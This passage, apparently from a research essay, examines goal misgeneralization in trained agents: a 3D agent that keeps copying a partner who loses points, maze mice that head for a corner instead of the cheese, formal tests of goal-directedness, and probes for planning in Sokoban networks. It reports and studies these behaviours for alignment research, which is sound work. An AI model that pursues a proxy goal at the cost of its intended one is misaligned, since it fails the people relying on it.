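In their plain-language account, Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as "follow the red agent", where red is the partner's colour. That description does not cover the third row, where there was no partner left to follow. In their technical paper, they describe the goal as imitating the demonstration. This fits all the episodes with a partner, and it correctly predicts that the agent will lose points after a bad partner has gone.

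### Could the agent have found the order alone?

For a failure to count as goal misgeneralization, Shah's group requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. With an anti-expert as its only partner, MEDAL-ADR would have had to find the correct order by trial and error. If it could not, its low score might reflect a missing skill as well as a wrong goal.

The evidence that it could is poor. The agent failed in the one plotted episode without a partner, and the CT measure suggests that this was typical. One can rewrite the formula as

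CT = (A_full + A_half)/(2E) − A_solo/E

If the agent never beats the expert, the first term is at most 1, so A_solo/E is at most 1 − CT. The researchers chose to analyze a version of the agent with an average CT of at least 0.80 in training, so its solo score averaged at most about a fifth of the expert's. This limit is approximate because an agent that only touches the edges of the spheres can be slightly faster than the expert.

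This does not settle the matter, because Shah and colleagues also count an agent as capable if it needs only a little further training. The similar agent in the flat world did become independent after learning to follow, while agents that had never had a partner learned only to avoid the spheres. MEDAL-ADR's earlier training may well have made independence easier to learn too. But the anti-expert test was harder. Its worlds were larger and had obstacles, and a random guess is right only 1 time in 12 with five spheres, compared with 1 time in 3 with the flat world's four. We therefore can't tell from the flat world how much extra training MEDAL-ADR would have needed.

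The episode in which the partner changed its route is better evidence because it largely avoids this problem. The agent had already followed the correct route for 900 steps, and the memory tests show that it could have repeated such a route if the partner had disappeared. To do well, it only had to keep following that route, without discovering anything new. But when the partner stayed and switched to an incorrect route, the agent followed it.

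This is a single plotted episode. Repeating the test many times would show how often the agent stays on the correct route. The anti-expert test has far more episodes, but the agent never sees a correct demonstration in them. A large test that began with an expert and switched to an anti-expert halfway through would address both limitations.

### Why the penalties do not stop it

A person in the agent's place would probably become suspicious after losing a few points. The network receives its previous reward at every step, so it has the information it needs, but it is unclear whether training rewarded using that information while a partner was visible.

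Training probably gave the agent very little reason to stop following its partner. The expert in training always visited the spheres in the right order, so an agent that followed it closely would seldom be penalized. When the agent was penalized, the most likely cause was its own movement error, such as brushing against a wrong sphere on the way to the right one, and the best response was to keep following.

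A few bad partners in training might have changed this. Suppose the agent touches a wrong sphere by accident on 1 visit in 20, and the partner is an anti-expert in 1 episode in 1,000. After k penalties in a row, the odds that the partner is an anti-expert are roughly 20ᵏ to 1,000. They are 1 to 50 after one penalty, 2 to 5 after two, and 8 to 1 after three, at which point the agent should stop following. But if bad partners never occur in training, no number of penalties makes one likely, and the agent can learn to follow indefinitely.

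In this sense, the agent sensibly infers from its experience that it should follow the anti-expert. It could still have the right goal, visiting the spheres in the correct order, and mistakenly believe that its partner knows the order. A similar question arose with the mouse that went to the yellow gem, but this agent gets repeated penalties and has plenty of time to correct itself. If no penalty ever changes its supposed belief about the partner, it behaves just as it would if its goal were to copy the partner.

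The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from the network's 512 memory values whether the partner was visible. A few values carried more than 90 percent of the classifier's weight, and they changed sharply when the partner appeared or disappeared. The researchers called these social neurons. A comparison agent trained without the attention loss had none. This shows that the network tracks whether the partner is visible, but it would need to do so whether copying was its goal or only a means to finding the right order.

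Another value, which they called the goal neuron, rose when the agent entered a sphere and stayed high until it left, even when entering the sphere earned nothing. Penalties made the rise smaller when the agent was alone, but not when the partner was there. The team suggests in the preprint that the neuron reflects an expectation of reward. If that is right, the partner's presence makes the network largely disregard penalties, as one would expect from an agent that had always had reliable partners. The evidence comes from a few example episodes, and nobody has shown that changing this neuron would make the agent stop following.

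It is also reasonable to call the behaviour a habit, but the habit cannot be as simple as moving towards whatever looks like a partner. The agent repeats a wrong route when no partner is in sight, so it must be acting on something it remembers. A habit of copying the latest demonstration would explain this, but in these tests that habit is hard to tell apart from a goal of copying the demonstration.

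The designers' intent is also somewhat uncertain. The agent was rewarded for visiting spheres in the correct order, but the team kept to worlds where copying worked better than acting independently, so they largely wanted an agent that copies its partner. They did not want it to copy a partner whose route loses points, though, and they describe the result as objective misgeneralisation. The intended goal is therefore clearer than in the maze with the yellow gem.

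### Training with unreliable partners

Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training the agent with varied partners, including some that make mistakes and some that pursue other goals. The agent might then learn whom to copy and when to explore by itself. They did not test this on MEDAL-ADR.

Adding random errors to the expert may not be enough to teach an agent when to stop following, because a partner that makes some errors can still be worth following. The existing agent never met such errors in training, yet it could still pick out and remember the best route when the expert's movements contained up to 30 percent noise, and it could succeed by following even at 50 percent. An agent also needs episodes in which the partner stays wrong long enough for the agent to learn this from the penalties. And it needs to be able to find the correct order of the spheres alone, or the best it can do after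 rejecting its partner is avoid them.

The closest later test of the idea, *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024), used simpler worlds. The researchers trained agents beside deliberately imperfect experts. They corrupted the information the expert received, so that it still moved purposefully but sometimes towards the wrong thing. The expert was always visible in the agent's first attempt at a task, less visible in each later attempt, and absent from the last. After training, the researchers removed the expert and let each new generation of agents learn from the best agent of the previous one.

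One of their tasks was to predict a hidden sequence of digits. Agents trained with very accurate experts did worse across the generations, which the researchers attributed to relying too much on others. Agents trained with very erratic experts did not learn to use others at all. In a second task, agents had to find goals in a hidden order on a 7 by 7 grid while seeing only the 3 by 3 cells in front of them. The best experts to train with were more accurate in this task than in the first, though still imperfect, probably because the agents first had to learn the harder skill of finding and following someone. Even then, scores usually dropped slightly in the last attempt or two, when the agents were mostly alone.

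These results support the proposal, but they do not show that it would stop MEDAL-ADR from following a partner that is consistently wrong. Cook and colleagues measured how well agents built on what others had learned, not how soon an agent abandons such a partner. The right amount of unreliability also differed between their two tasks, so a designer would have to find it by experiment.

The earlier gridworld agents seem to have depended less on their partners. Ndousse and colleagues alternated training with experts and training alone, and their agents did better alone than agents that had trained only alone. They report that these agents followed experts within an episode only when doing so helped them. Agents in the gridworld can also change colour as they earn rewards, and a penalty turns them back to red (see *Goal cycle environments*), so an agent could see that its partner was doing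 badly. In GoalCycle3D, human players see each avatar's score floating above it, but the agent's rays do not detect the score, so MEDAL-ADR has to judge the partner by the rewards it receives itself.

People in a comparable experiment did take their own success into account. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (2022), participants searched a field for high-scoring places alongside bots whose scores they could not see. Participants preferred to copy bots that had stopped moving, which suggested the bots had found a good place, but only when the participants were not scoring well themselves.

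Reinforcement learning can produce selective copying too. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning*, Ha and Jeong (2022) let a model-free agent learn when and whom to copy in a cooperative game on a network. The agent did better than fixed rules such as copying the most successful neighbour or following the majority. It chose among copying strategies rather than steering a body through a landscape, so we can infer little from the result about how hard selective copying would be to learn in 3D.

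An agent with enough experience of bad partners could learn the correct route from the anti-expert. The anti-expert always moves wrongly, so each move connects two spheres that are not neighbours on the correct route. Once the anti-expert has moved between all five such pairs, the remaining five pairs make up the route.

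## Tests that separate a wrong goal from a habit or a lost skill

A mouse that walks to an empty corner may have the wrong goal, be following a habit, or have lost part of its skill. Langosco and colleagues offer a way to calculate which explanation fits best. They took the method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which examines when it makes more sense to describe something by a goal than by a rule.

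### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we explain some things mechanically and others by what they want. Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground does, because they account for its parabolic path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues made this comparison exact for something that moves through a gridworld.

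Here, a device follows a fixed rule that depends only on its last move and the contents of the cell ahead, such as turning at a wall and otherwise going straight. An agent has a goal cell and takes a shortest route to it. Both make mistakes with some probability ε, in which case they make a different move.

Someone who sees only the path does not know the goal, the rule or the error rate, so the calculation averages over all the possibilities. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, any accessible cell can be the goal. For a path τ,

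P(τ | agent) = Σ P(τ | R) × η(R), summed over all goals R

P(τ | device) = Σ P(τ | d) × η(d), summed over all rules d

Here η(R) and η(d) are the weights that each goal and each rule has before anyone sees the path. Langosco and colleagues gave all goals the same weight, and all rules the same weight. If an agent and a device are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | τ) = P(τ | agent) / (P(τ | agent) + P(τ | device))

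Under one formal definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new situation and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. The probability under the agent explanation is a sum over possible goals, and the terms of that sum also show which goals explain a path best.

For example, suppose a path has 20 steps, each of which is the only best move towards a certain cell. An agent heading for that cell with error rate ε makes all 20 moves with probability (1 − ε)²⁰, which averages to 1/21 over all error rates from 0 to 1. If the maze has 300 possible goal cells and only this one fits the path, P(τ | agent) is about 1/6,300. A policy that picks one of four directions at random at each step would take the same path about once in a trillion tries.

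The device explanation fits repetitive paths well, because the same surroundings keep leading to the same move. When Orseau and colleagues moved a figure in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to 1 that it was a device. In another example, the figure took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36. The odds were still almost 100,000 to 1 that it was an agent, so an inefficient route does not rule out a goal.

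### Four scripted paths

Langosco and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of path on a 20 by 20 grid. They report the negative logarithm of each probability, so a smaller number means a better explanation.

| Kind of path | Agent explanation | Device explanation | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, which is where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
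| Moves mostly at random from a new starting place | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old place is an example of goal misgeneralization. Orseau and colleagues used natural logarithms, so the difference of 15.9 between 30 and 14.1 means that the path is e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as probable under the agent explanation as under the alternative. If the two explanations were equally likely at the start, the odds are now about 8 million to 1 in favour of an agent.

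The random path represents a capability failure. Its published probability of being an agent, 0.0674, corresponds to odds of about 14 to 1 in favour of a device, a much weaker result. These paths lasted about 50 steps, and choosing randomly among four directions at each of 50 steps gives any particular path a negative log probability of 69.3. The device explanation therefore fit the paths no better than chance, and it was favoured only because the agent explanation fit slightly worse. "Device" here mostly means that no goal fits.

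The numbers are comparable only within a row, because longer paths are less probable under either explanation. The paper does not explain why the first two rows differ so much, although its appendix describes both kinds of path as shortest routes from a random start to the same fixed cell.

The researchers scripted all four kinds of path, so none came from a trained network. The script for the second row imitates the mice that went to the corner in the maze experiment, but it always takes a perfect route. The test therefore shows that the definition sorts clear cases correctly, but not that the trained mice or any of the other trained agents meet it.

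Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the method is hard to use in practice because it requires a sensible set of possible goals and quickly becomes too slow in large worlds. But it should be manageable in small mazes. Someone could record a trained mouse's moves in the test mazes and run the same calculation on them.

The keys game would need a version of the test that allows an agent to switch goals. Orseau and colleagues moved a figure towards one balloon and then, before it arrived, towards another. The negative log probability of this movement, where lower means a better fit, was 64.5 for a device, 92.1 for an agent with a single goal and 30.3 for an agent that could switch goals. Langosco and colleagues left out switching, so their version might well classify a mouse that collects keys perfectly as a device, because its target changes with each key.

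A high score for the agent explanation also rules out only simple habits. The devices in the calculation respond to a single cell, but a trained network receives the whole maze and can learn much more complex reactions. Orseau and colleagues accept that a purely reactive system may be best described as having a goal. Their example is AlphaGo's move-proposing network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead.

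### Later measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also ask how well a goal predicts behaviour, but they compare it with random choice instead of a set of rules. For a given goal, they consider policies that pursue it with different degrees of reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. They take the one that best predicts what the system does and calculate its maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision,

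MEG = average of log P(action | best-fitting goal-seeker) − log(1 / number of actions)

For a series of decisions, they add up the results.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting goal-seeker does the same, so the average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Guessing at random gives log ½, or −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69.

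A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, since the cheese's position predicts its moves just as well. Similarly, an agent that follows an anti-expert could have a high MEG for the sphere reward while losing points as efficiently as possible. MacDermott and colleagues mention the simple remedy of making MEG negative when a policy does worse than random.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on a 4 by 10 gridworld called CliffWorld, using policies deliberately made random to different degrees. MEG fell as the policies became more random. MEG for the true reward also fell when the goal area was enlarged, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

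MEG depends on the environment in which it is measured. In training mazes with the cheese in the corner, the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner predict a mouse's moves equally well. In test mazes, the corner goal should predict them better if the mouse has learned to go there. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should still predict behaviour after a distribution shift, while a spurious one should not, but they leave this test to future work.

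Rajcic and Søgaard criticize such measures using the example of a mouse near a black hole. The mouse falls in whichever way it goes, so even random movement looks like perfect pursuit of the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how one sets up the model. They also point out that the calculation can become unmanageable when two mice compete for the cheese, because each one's best move depends on the other's. This problem is less serious for the 3D agent that follows a partner, because the partner is a program with a predetermined policy and one could treat it as part of the environment.

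Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a system uses its abilities for a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (best return its abilities allow − random return)

One study tested eight language models on tasks with toy blocks, and separately tested the skills those tasks require. It then scored how fully each model used its abilities, where 1 means full use, 0 means the model does no better than acting at random, and a negative score means it does worse than that. For example, a model that is trying to build the highest possible tower should measure each block several times, because the measurements are noisy. The models often took too few measurements when building a tower, even if they could estimate a block's height well as a separate task.

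This comes close to what Shah's group requires, since a low score shows that a system is not using skills it has, once we have established that it has them. For the 3D agent with the anti-expert, the numerator is clearly negative, but nobody has measured the denominator, which depends on how well the agent could find the right order by itself.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a language model's moves in a gridworld with the shortest routes. The model did about equally well when the researchers mirrored the grids, rotated them, or swapped the start with the goal. In grids with a useless key, 75 percent of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. The same count for a key-hoarding mouse would show whether it was wandering or going after keys.

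Nobody appears to have applied any of these measures to the trained agents in the published cases of goal misgeneralization. Brown and Young came closest, finding consistent preferences across objects, but in their own maze agents.

### Four behavioural checks

Simpler checks can also help to tell a wrong goal from a habit or a lost skill.

An agent that does worse than random is probably doing something systematic. This evidence is most convincing in a game with penalties, where an agent that breaks down and stands still loses nothing. The 3D agent paired with the anti-expert clearly did worse than random in such a game. In a maze with no penalties, the check means little, because a mouse that is merely stuck also does worse than a random one, which sometimes finds the cheese.

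For such games, hiding the target makes a better comparison. When Shah and colleagues hid the coin in their own version of CoinRun, their agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, which suggests that the agent got coins only by running into them by chance. Langosco and colleagues had found a slight difference in their experiment.

Another test is whether the agent finds a new route when the layout changes. An agent that has memorized a series of moves will fail in a new maze. The corner-seeking mice passed this test, since they reached the corner in mazes they had not seen before. Langosco and colleagues generated winding mazes, where the way to the corner often leads away from it at first, so a mouse that just kept moving up and right would usually get stuck. But such mazes typically have only one route between two places, so they cannot be used to test whether a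 mouse would take a detour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used more open mazes, where one could block a mouse's path after it sets out, but they do not report trying this.

Changing the layout can also distinguish between two possible goals. Langosco and colleagues replaced the wall at the end of CoinRun levels with one that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through each time, which fits "go right" better than "go to the wall". But the critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, so the agent's moves and its reward estimates suggest different proxies.

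Another check is to compare the agent with a script that pursues the proxy, as Barnett proposed for the keys game. If the agent has learned the proxy, it should do nearly as well at it as the script. An even more useful check adds a script that pursues the intended goal and counts only the moments when the two scripts choose different actions. Suppose there are 10 such moments, and the agent matches the proxy script in 8 of them. If an agent follows its own goal 90 percent of the time at such moments, independently each time, this result is 9⁶, or about 530,000, times as likely for an agent that pursues the proxy as for one that pursues the intended goal.

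Nobody has published a comparison of an agent with both a greedy script and one that chops sustainably. The measure of affinity for trees comes closest, but it uses only the greedy script. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their mice by how well they reached the corner, which tests the same idea without a script.

The remaining test is to train the agent a little more and see whether it then pursues the intended goal. Shah and colleagues define being capable of a task this way, and give the example of an imaginary assistant that books flights by weighing price, number of stops and whether the flight is at night. It wrongly infers from a few of its user's past choices that she likes expensive night flights. Changing the weights would correct this, so the assistant is capable of choosing the flights she wants, but it has no way to count daytime flights and so isn't capable of choosing the trip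 with the fewest.

One could test a corner-seeking mouse by training it further in mazes with the cheese in random places and comparing it with a new network trained in the same mazes. If the old mouse learned to reach the cheese in 5 million steps and the new one needed 100 million, the old mouse must have already had most of the necessary skill. If both needed about the same time, the old mouse's failure might have been partly a lack of skill. The definition sets no threshold for how much faster the old mouse must learn.

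None of the published cases includes this comparison. The closest is Tree Gridworld, where the agent's training simply continued.

| Case | Worse than random | New route in a new layout | Comparison with a proxy-seeker | Quick retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Not reported | Yes, in new mazes | Partly, through a reward for reaching the corner | Not reported |
| Yellow gem | No agreed reward to compare | Yes, in new mazes | Not reported | Not reported |
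| Surplus keys | Not reported | Yes, in new mazes | Partly, through the number of keys carried | Not reported |
| Surplus shields | Not reported | Partly, since the monsters move | Only with other trained agents | Not reported |
| Felled trees | Not reported | Partly, since the trees' positions vary | Partly, through a greedy script | Partly, through continued learning |
| Wrong partner in 3D | Yes | Yes, in new landscapes | Not reported | Not reported |

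### How the examples were chosen

Even a case that passed all four checks could be rare. Researchers designed most of these games to produce goal misgeneralization, and Rohin Shah's group adjusted Monster Gridworld until it did. Shah has said that the group also tried many other ideas that never worked well enough to publish. He and his colleagues point out that their designed examples provide little information about how likely the failure is in practice.

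The 3D agent is not a random example, although nobody designed it to fail. Shah's group heard about it from Ed Hughes, who helped build it, and he would have had no failure to report if the agent had learned to ignore bad partners.

Selection could also make the case for a wrong goal look stronger than it is. Someone who tries enough games, and enough descriptions of what the agents do in them, will eventually find an agent whose erratic behaviour seems purposeful. This is less of a worry when researchers predict the wrong goal in advance. Hubinger had suggested the corner experiment, and Barnett the keys experiment, before anyone trained the agents. Repeating an experiment also helps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found the corner-seeking again in their own maze game.

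One reply to the selection objection is that a single genuine counterexample refutes the claim that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal, however many attempts to find one failed first. Langosco and colleagues draw this kind of conclusion when they say that training an agent on a reward does not ensure that it learns to pursue that reward.

I think this reply works for that conclusion, but it makes the quality of each case matter more, since a doubtful counterexample refutes nothing. It also doesn't help anyone estimate how often the failure will occur.

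To estimate how often agents learn the wrong goal, researchers would have to choose their tests before seeing the results. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how this failure depends on the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, but only in games they had built so that the proxy was known. Brown and Young were more systematic and studied agents with 190 different training histories, but the training did not establish which choice was right, so their study cannot show how many agents failed.

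Shah and colleagues suggest taking a trained agent, varying the features that stayed fixed during its training, and counting how many of the changes cause goal misgeneralization. In a maze game, these features might include the position of the cheese, the size of the maze and the colour of the walls. If 3 changes out of 20 made the mouse competently pursue something else, the rate would be 15 percent for that game and that list of features. A different list could give a very different rate, so researchers would also have to explain how they chose the list.

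## How much planning each agent plausibly did

Behavioural tests can show that an agent is heading for the wrong thing, but they often can't show whether it is planning or following well-learned rules. Nobody has directly tested most of these agents for planning. Their network designs give some indication, as does how simple a process could produce each behaviour. Researchers have also looked inside one of the maze-solving mouse agents and a similar agent that does seem to plan.

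### What each network could compute

Langosco and colleagues used the same network design in all their games, a published one with its memory left out. They also did not stack frames, which would have given the network several recent images at once. Each move therefore comes from a single pass through the network on one image. If the mouse planned a route to the corner, it had to do so within that pass, take the first step, and plan again from the next image.

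This does not rule out planning. The walls don't move, so an agent that plans afresh at every step can arrive at the same route each time. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without memory that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. But a single pass through the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how far ahead it can plan. An agent with memory could carry a half-finished plan to the next step.

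Shah and colleagues' gridworld agents probably had a memory. The group's own CoinRun network has layers that process the image, then a memory of 256 units, then layers that choose the move and estimate the return. For Monster Gridworld and Tree Gridworld, they replaced the image-processing layers with two much smaller ones and changed some training settings. They don't mention changing the memory, so both agents presumably kept it.

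Each of the two small layers combines a square only with its immediate neighbours. After both layers, the values for a square depend only on squares up to two away, so the layers can relate things at most four squares apart. Any comparison between a nearby shield and a distant apple has to happen later, in the memory or the output layers.

The 3D agent had a memory and could repeat a route after its partner had left, but repeating a remembered route does not require planning.

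### The simplest process behind each behaviour

If a simple process can fully explain an agent's behaviour, that behaviour is not evidence of planning, even if the agent did plan. Evidence of planning requires an observation that the simple process could not produce.

| Agent | Simplest process that fits | What would go beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to the corner | Rule out dead ends and take the way that remains | Reliably taking the shorter of two open routes |
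| Mouse that goes to the gem | The same, towards whatever looks like the target | The same |
| Mouse that collects keys | Go to the nearest key and open chests in passing | Leaving the nearest key for later when that shortens the whole trip |
| Agent that collects shields | Go to the nearest shield, with some pull towards apples | Passing up a shield that a distant monster will reach first |
| Agent that fells trees | Go to the nearest tree, later only if enough are standing | Changing how much it chops when trees start growing back differently |
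| 3D agent | Stay with the partner, then repeat the remembered path | Taking a shortcut that the partner never showed |

The mouse that goes to the corner never has to compare routes, because its mazes have no loops. This weakens the case that it plans, although its ability to find its way through winding mazes makes it look like the best candidate.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post on work done at the research organization FAR AI, describes a network that solves mazes by a very simple method. The researcher trained it on 9 by 9 mazes, with the correct path as the training target, then observed it on a 33 by 33 maze. The network appeared to mark dead ends as closed and the start and goal as open, then spread these marks along the corridors. It marked a junction once all but one of the junction's branches were marked, and if those branches were all closed,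 it marked the junction closed too. At the end, only the path from start to goal remained open.

The mouse's network may do something similar, closing off the dead ends it can detect and taking the remaining route. The comparison is loose, because the FAR AI network learned from correct paths and could run for many rounds, whereas the mouse learned from rewards and has a fixed number of layers. Mazes with loops would be a better test. Filling dead ends leaves both routes around a loop open, so a mouse that regularly took the shorter one, even when the longer one started out towards the corner, would need some way of comparing them.

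The mouse that collects keys also has to find its way through a maze, but it may choose its targets by a very simple rule, such as always going to the nearest key. Suppose it stands in a corridor with one key 2 steps to its left, another 1 step to its right and a third 5 steps to its right. Following that rule, it would walk 1 step right, 3 left and 7 right, for a total of 11. A mouse that compared the possible orders would walk 2 steps left and 7 right, for a total of 9.

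The published description does not show which of these the mouse would do. It tried to reach the icons of keys it was already carrying, which fits the simple rule much better than a plan. But even a mouse that could plan might go to the nearest key, because with the discount factor Langosco and colleagues used, arriving two steps earlier raises a reward's value by only about 0.2 percent.

Monster Gridworld requires less planning. The grid has no inner walls, so an agent can reach a shield just by comparing its own position with the shield's. An agent that moves towards shields and away from nearby monsters could look quite clever without predicting where the monsters will be. Rohin Shah recalls that agents in an early version did not learn to choose efficient paths, which suggests that this skill was not easy to learn.

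The agent in Tree Gridworld may not have been planning ahead, even though by the end of its main run it left trees standing as if to let more grow. Training had already exposed it to the consequences of cutting down too many trees, and could have taught it a rule such as "go to the nearest tree if at least seven are standing", which takes no foresight to apply.

The affinity test gives a weak hint that the agent was following a rule. In that test, every chopped tree reappeared at once, so the agent gained nothing by holding back, but it still showed almost no affinity for trees when there were six or fewer. If it had used its memory to work out how trees were growing back, it might have noticed the instant regrowth after chopping a few by accident. However, an agent that planned with a fixed idea of how trees grow would have held back too.

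The 3D agent can leave most of the route-finding to its partner, because following closely takes it around the obstacles. The obstacles stay in place when the partner disappears, so the agent can still retrace the path it remembers. There would be better evidence of planning if the agent went straight from one sphere to another after its partner had taken a long detour between them.

### What evidence of planning looks like

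The best evidence that a model-free agent can plan comes from Sokoban. In the version Bush and colleagues used, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 board. It cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost. An agent that does not look ahead can therefore make a level unsolvable, whereas most mistakes in the maze and key games only delay the agent.

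The agent's network has three layers. Each has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. All three layers run three times before each move. The researchers wanted to know whether this memory contained plans, whether the plans developed as planning would require, and whether they affected what the agent did.

The first tests used probes, simple classifiers trained to read information out of a network. One probe took the network's activations for a single square and predicted in which direction, if any, the agent would next push a box off it. Another predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so the network had already computed something about the agent's future moves.

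Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some levels the first route was impossible, and a longer one that worked replaced it. Several routes seemed to grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the agent's memory to see whether its behavior changed. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. Then they altered the memory's values for a few squares so that the probe would read "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. With these changes in the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8 percent of the time when the route was for its own walk and 80.6 percent when it was for a box it pushed. Random changes of similar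 size produced the long-route solution an average of 27.8 and 4.1 percent of the time, respectively.

When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, its network ran 15 more times, and the routes they read from its memory better predicted what it later did. During the first 50 million steps of training, extra time began to help the agent solve more levels at about the stage when its memory began to contain usable routes.

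*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) includes much the same points in a checklist of signs of planning in trained agents. One item is that the stored information should predict several future steps, not just the next move, since any network that chooses a move must contain information about that move just before making it.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how a network of the same type builds its plans. They found that they could read the plans without a probe. Each layer's memory consists of 32 grids, called channels, and many of these channels each stand for one direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

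The plan starts as a few high values next to the boxes and targets. In each round, learned connections extend it by a square or so, straight ahead if possible and around a corner if not. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. If two paths for the same box compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

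To check that the plans matter, the researchers erased what 59 of these path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recompute the channels from the current picture. The solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3 percent. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random seeds.

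They also used their account of the network to improve it. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 level after they made the connections that extend paths 1.4 times as strong.

The network does not appear to add up the step penalties along each route. Sokoban deducts 0.1 points for every step, but the values in the path channels do not reflect a path's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

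Most of these tests would be possible on the agents that pursued wrong goals, but the extra-time test would not work on the mice. If a mouse without memory stands still in a maze where nothing moves, it sees the same picture again and its network repeats the same calculation. Agents with memory could benefit from waiting, but the test would require freezing the monsters.

The Sokoban findings also may not apply to other environments. The Sokoban network's memory matches the board square by square, which suits planning on a grid, and planning is unusually useful in the game. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

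### Inside a mouse that seeks cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed the internals of one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During this agent's training, the cheese could be anywhere in a 5 by 5 region at the upper right of the maze, rather than always in the corner.

The researchers focused on mazes where the paths to the cheese and the upper right corner diverge at some square, so the mouse has to choose between them. In 5,239 such mazes with the cheese outside the training region, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4 percent of the time, so this mouse did not simply ignore it. In some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

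Three distances predicted fairly well whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Predictions based on them were right 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would.

An agent that compared routes would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, because later rewards count for less, but not to the straight-line distance, which ignores walls. Yet the mouse was more attracted to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even after controlling for the number of steps. The distances are correlated, so it is hard to separate their effects completely.

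*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), a forum post by the same researchers, reports that in one maze the mouse made a detour of four squares to get the cheese. In another, it did not go two squares out of its way for cheese that was closer by either measure but farther from the upper right.

This looks more like a set of learned attractions than a comparison of drawbacks and rewards. But it only concerns what the mouse heads for. A mouse could choose its target by how close it looks and still work out a route to it.

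Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. They tested this by replacing the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40 percent when it was in different places.

The researchers could steer the mouse by setting one of 32,768 values to a high number. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze, as though cheese were there. This worked best near the mouse's usual route to the upper right. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the mouse's average probability of taking each correct step towards the chosen square was about 0.65. Changing all 11 channels raised it to about 0.70. Putting real cheese on the square worked even better, so other parts of the network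 must also respond to cheese.

The pull of the cheese and the pull of the corner seem partly separate. The researchers recorded how the network's activations changed when they added cheese to a maze, then subtracted this difference while the mouse was moving. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese. A similar change drew it farther into the upper right corner, and the two changes also worked when combined. The reverse changes had little effect, so neither pull could be both strengthened and weakened this way.

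A reader of the forum post asked why the researchers considered one of the cheese channels part of the mouse's motivation, when it might only represent where the cheese is. One person replied that motivation must ultimately consist of simple mechanical parts, and that it is reasonable to call a part motivational if it draws the mouse to wherever the cheese seems to be.

These channels indicate where something is, whereas the path channels in Sokoban indicate future moves. Changing them sends the mouse to another place, which shows that the network uses a target's position but doesn't show how it finds the way there. Mini and colleagues do not report looking for planned moves.

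The network's architecture limits where it could compute such a plan. According to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, each convolutional layer passes information only to nearby positions, and the fully connected layers come at the end. Halfway through the network, cheese in one corner of the image has affected only part of each channel. If the network computes a route across a large maze, it must do much of that computation in the remaining layers.

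### Does it matter whether an agent searches?

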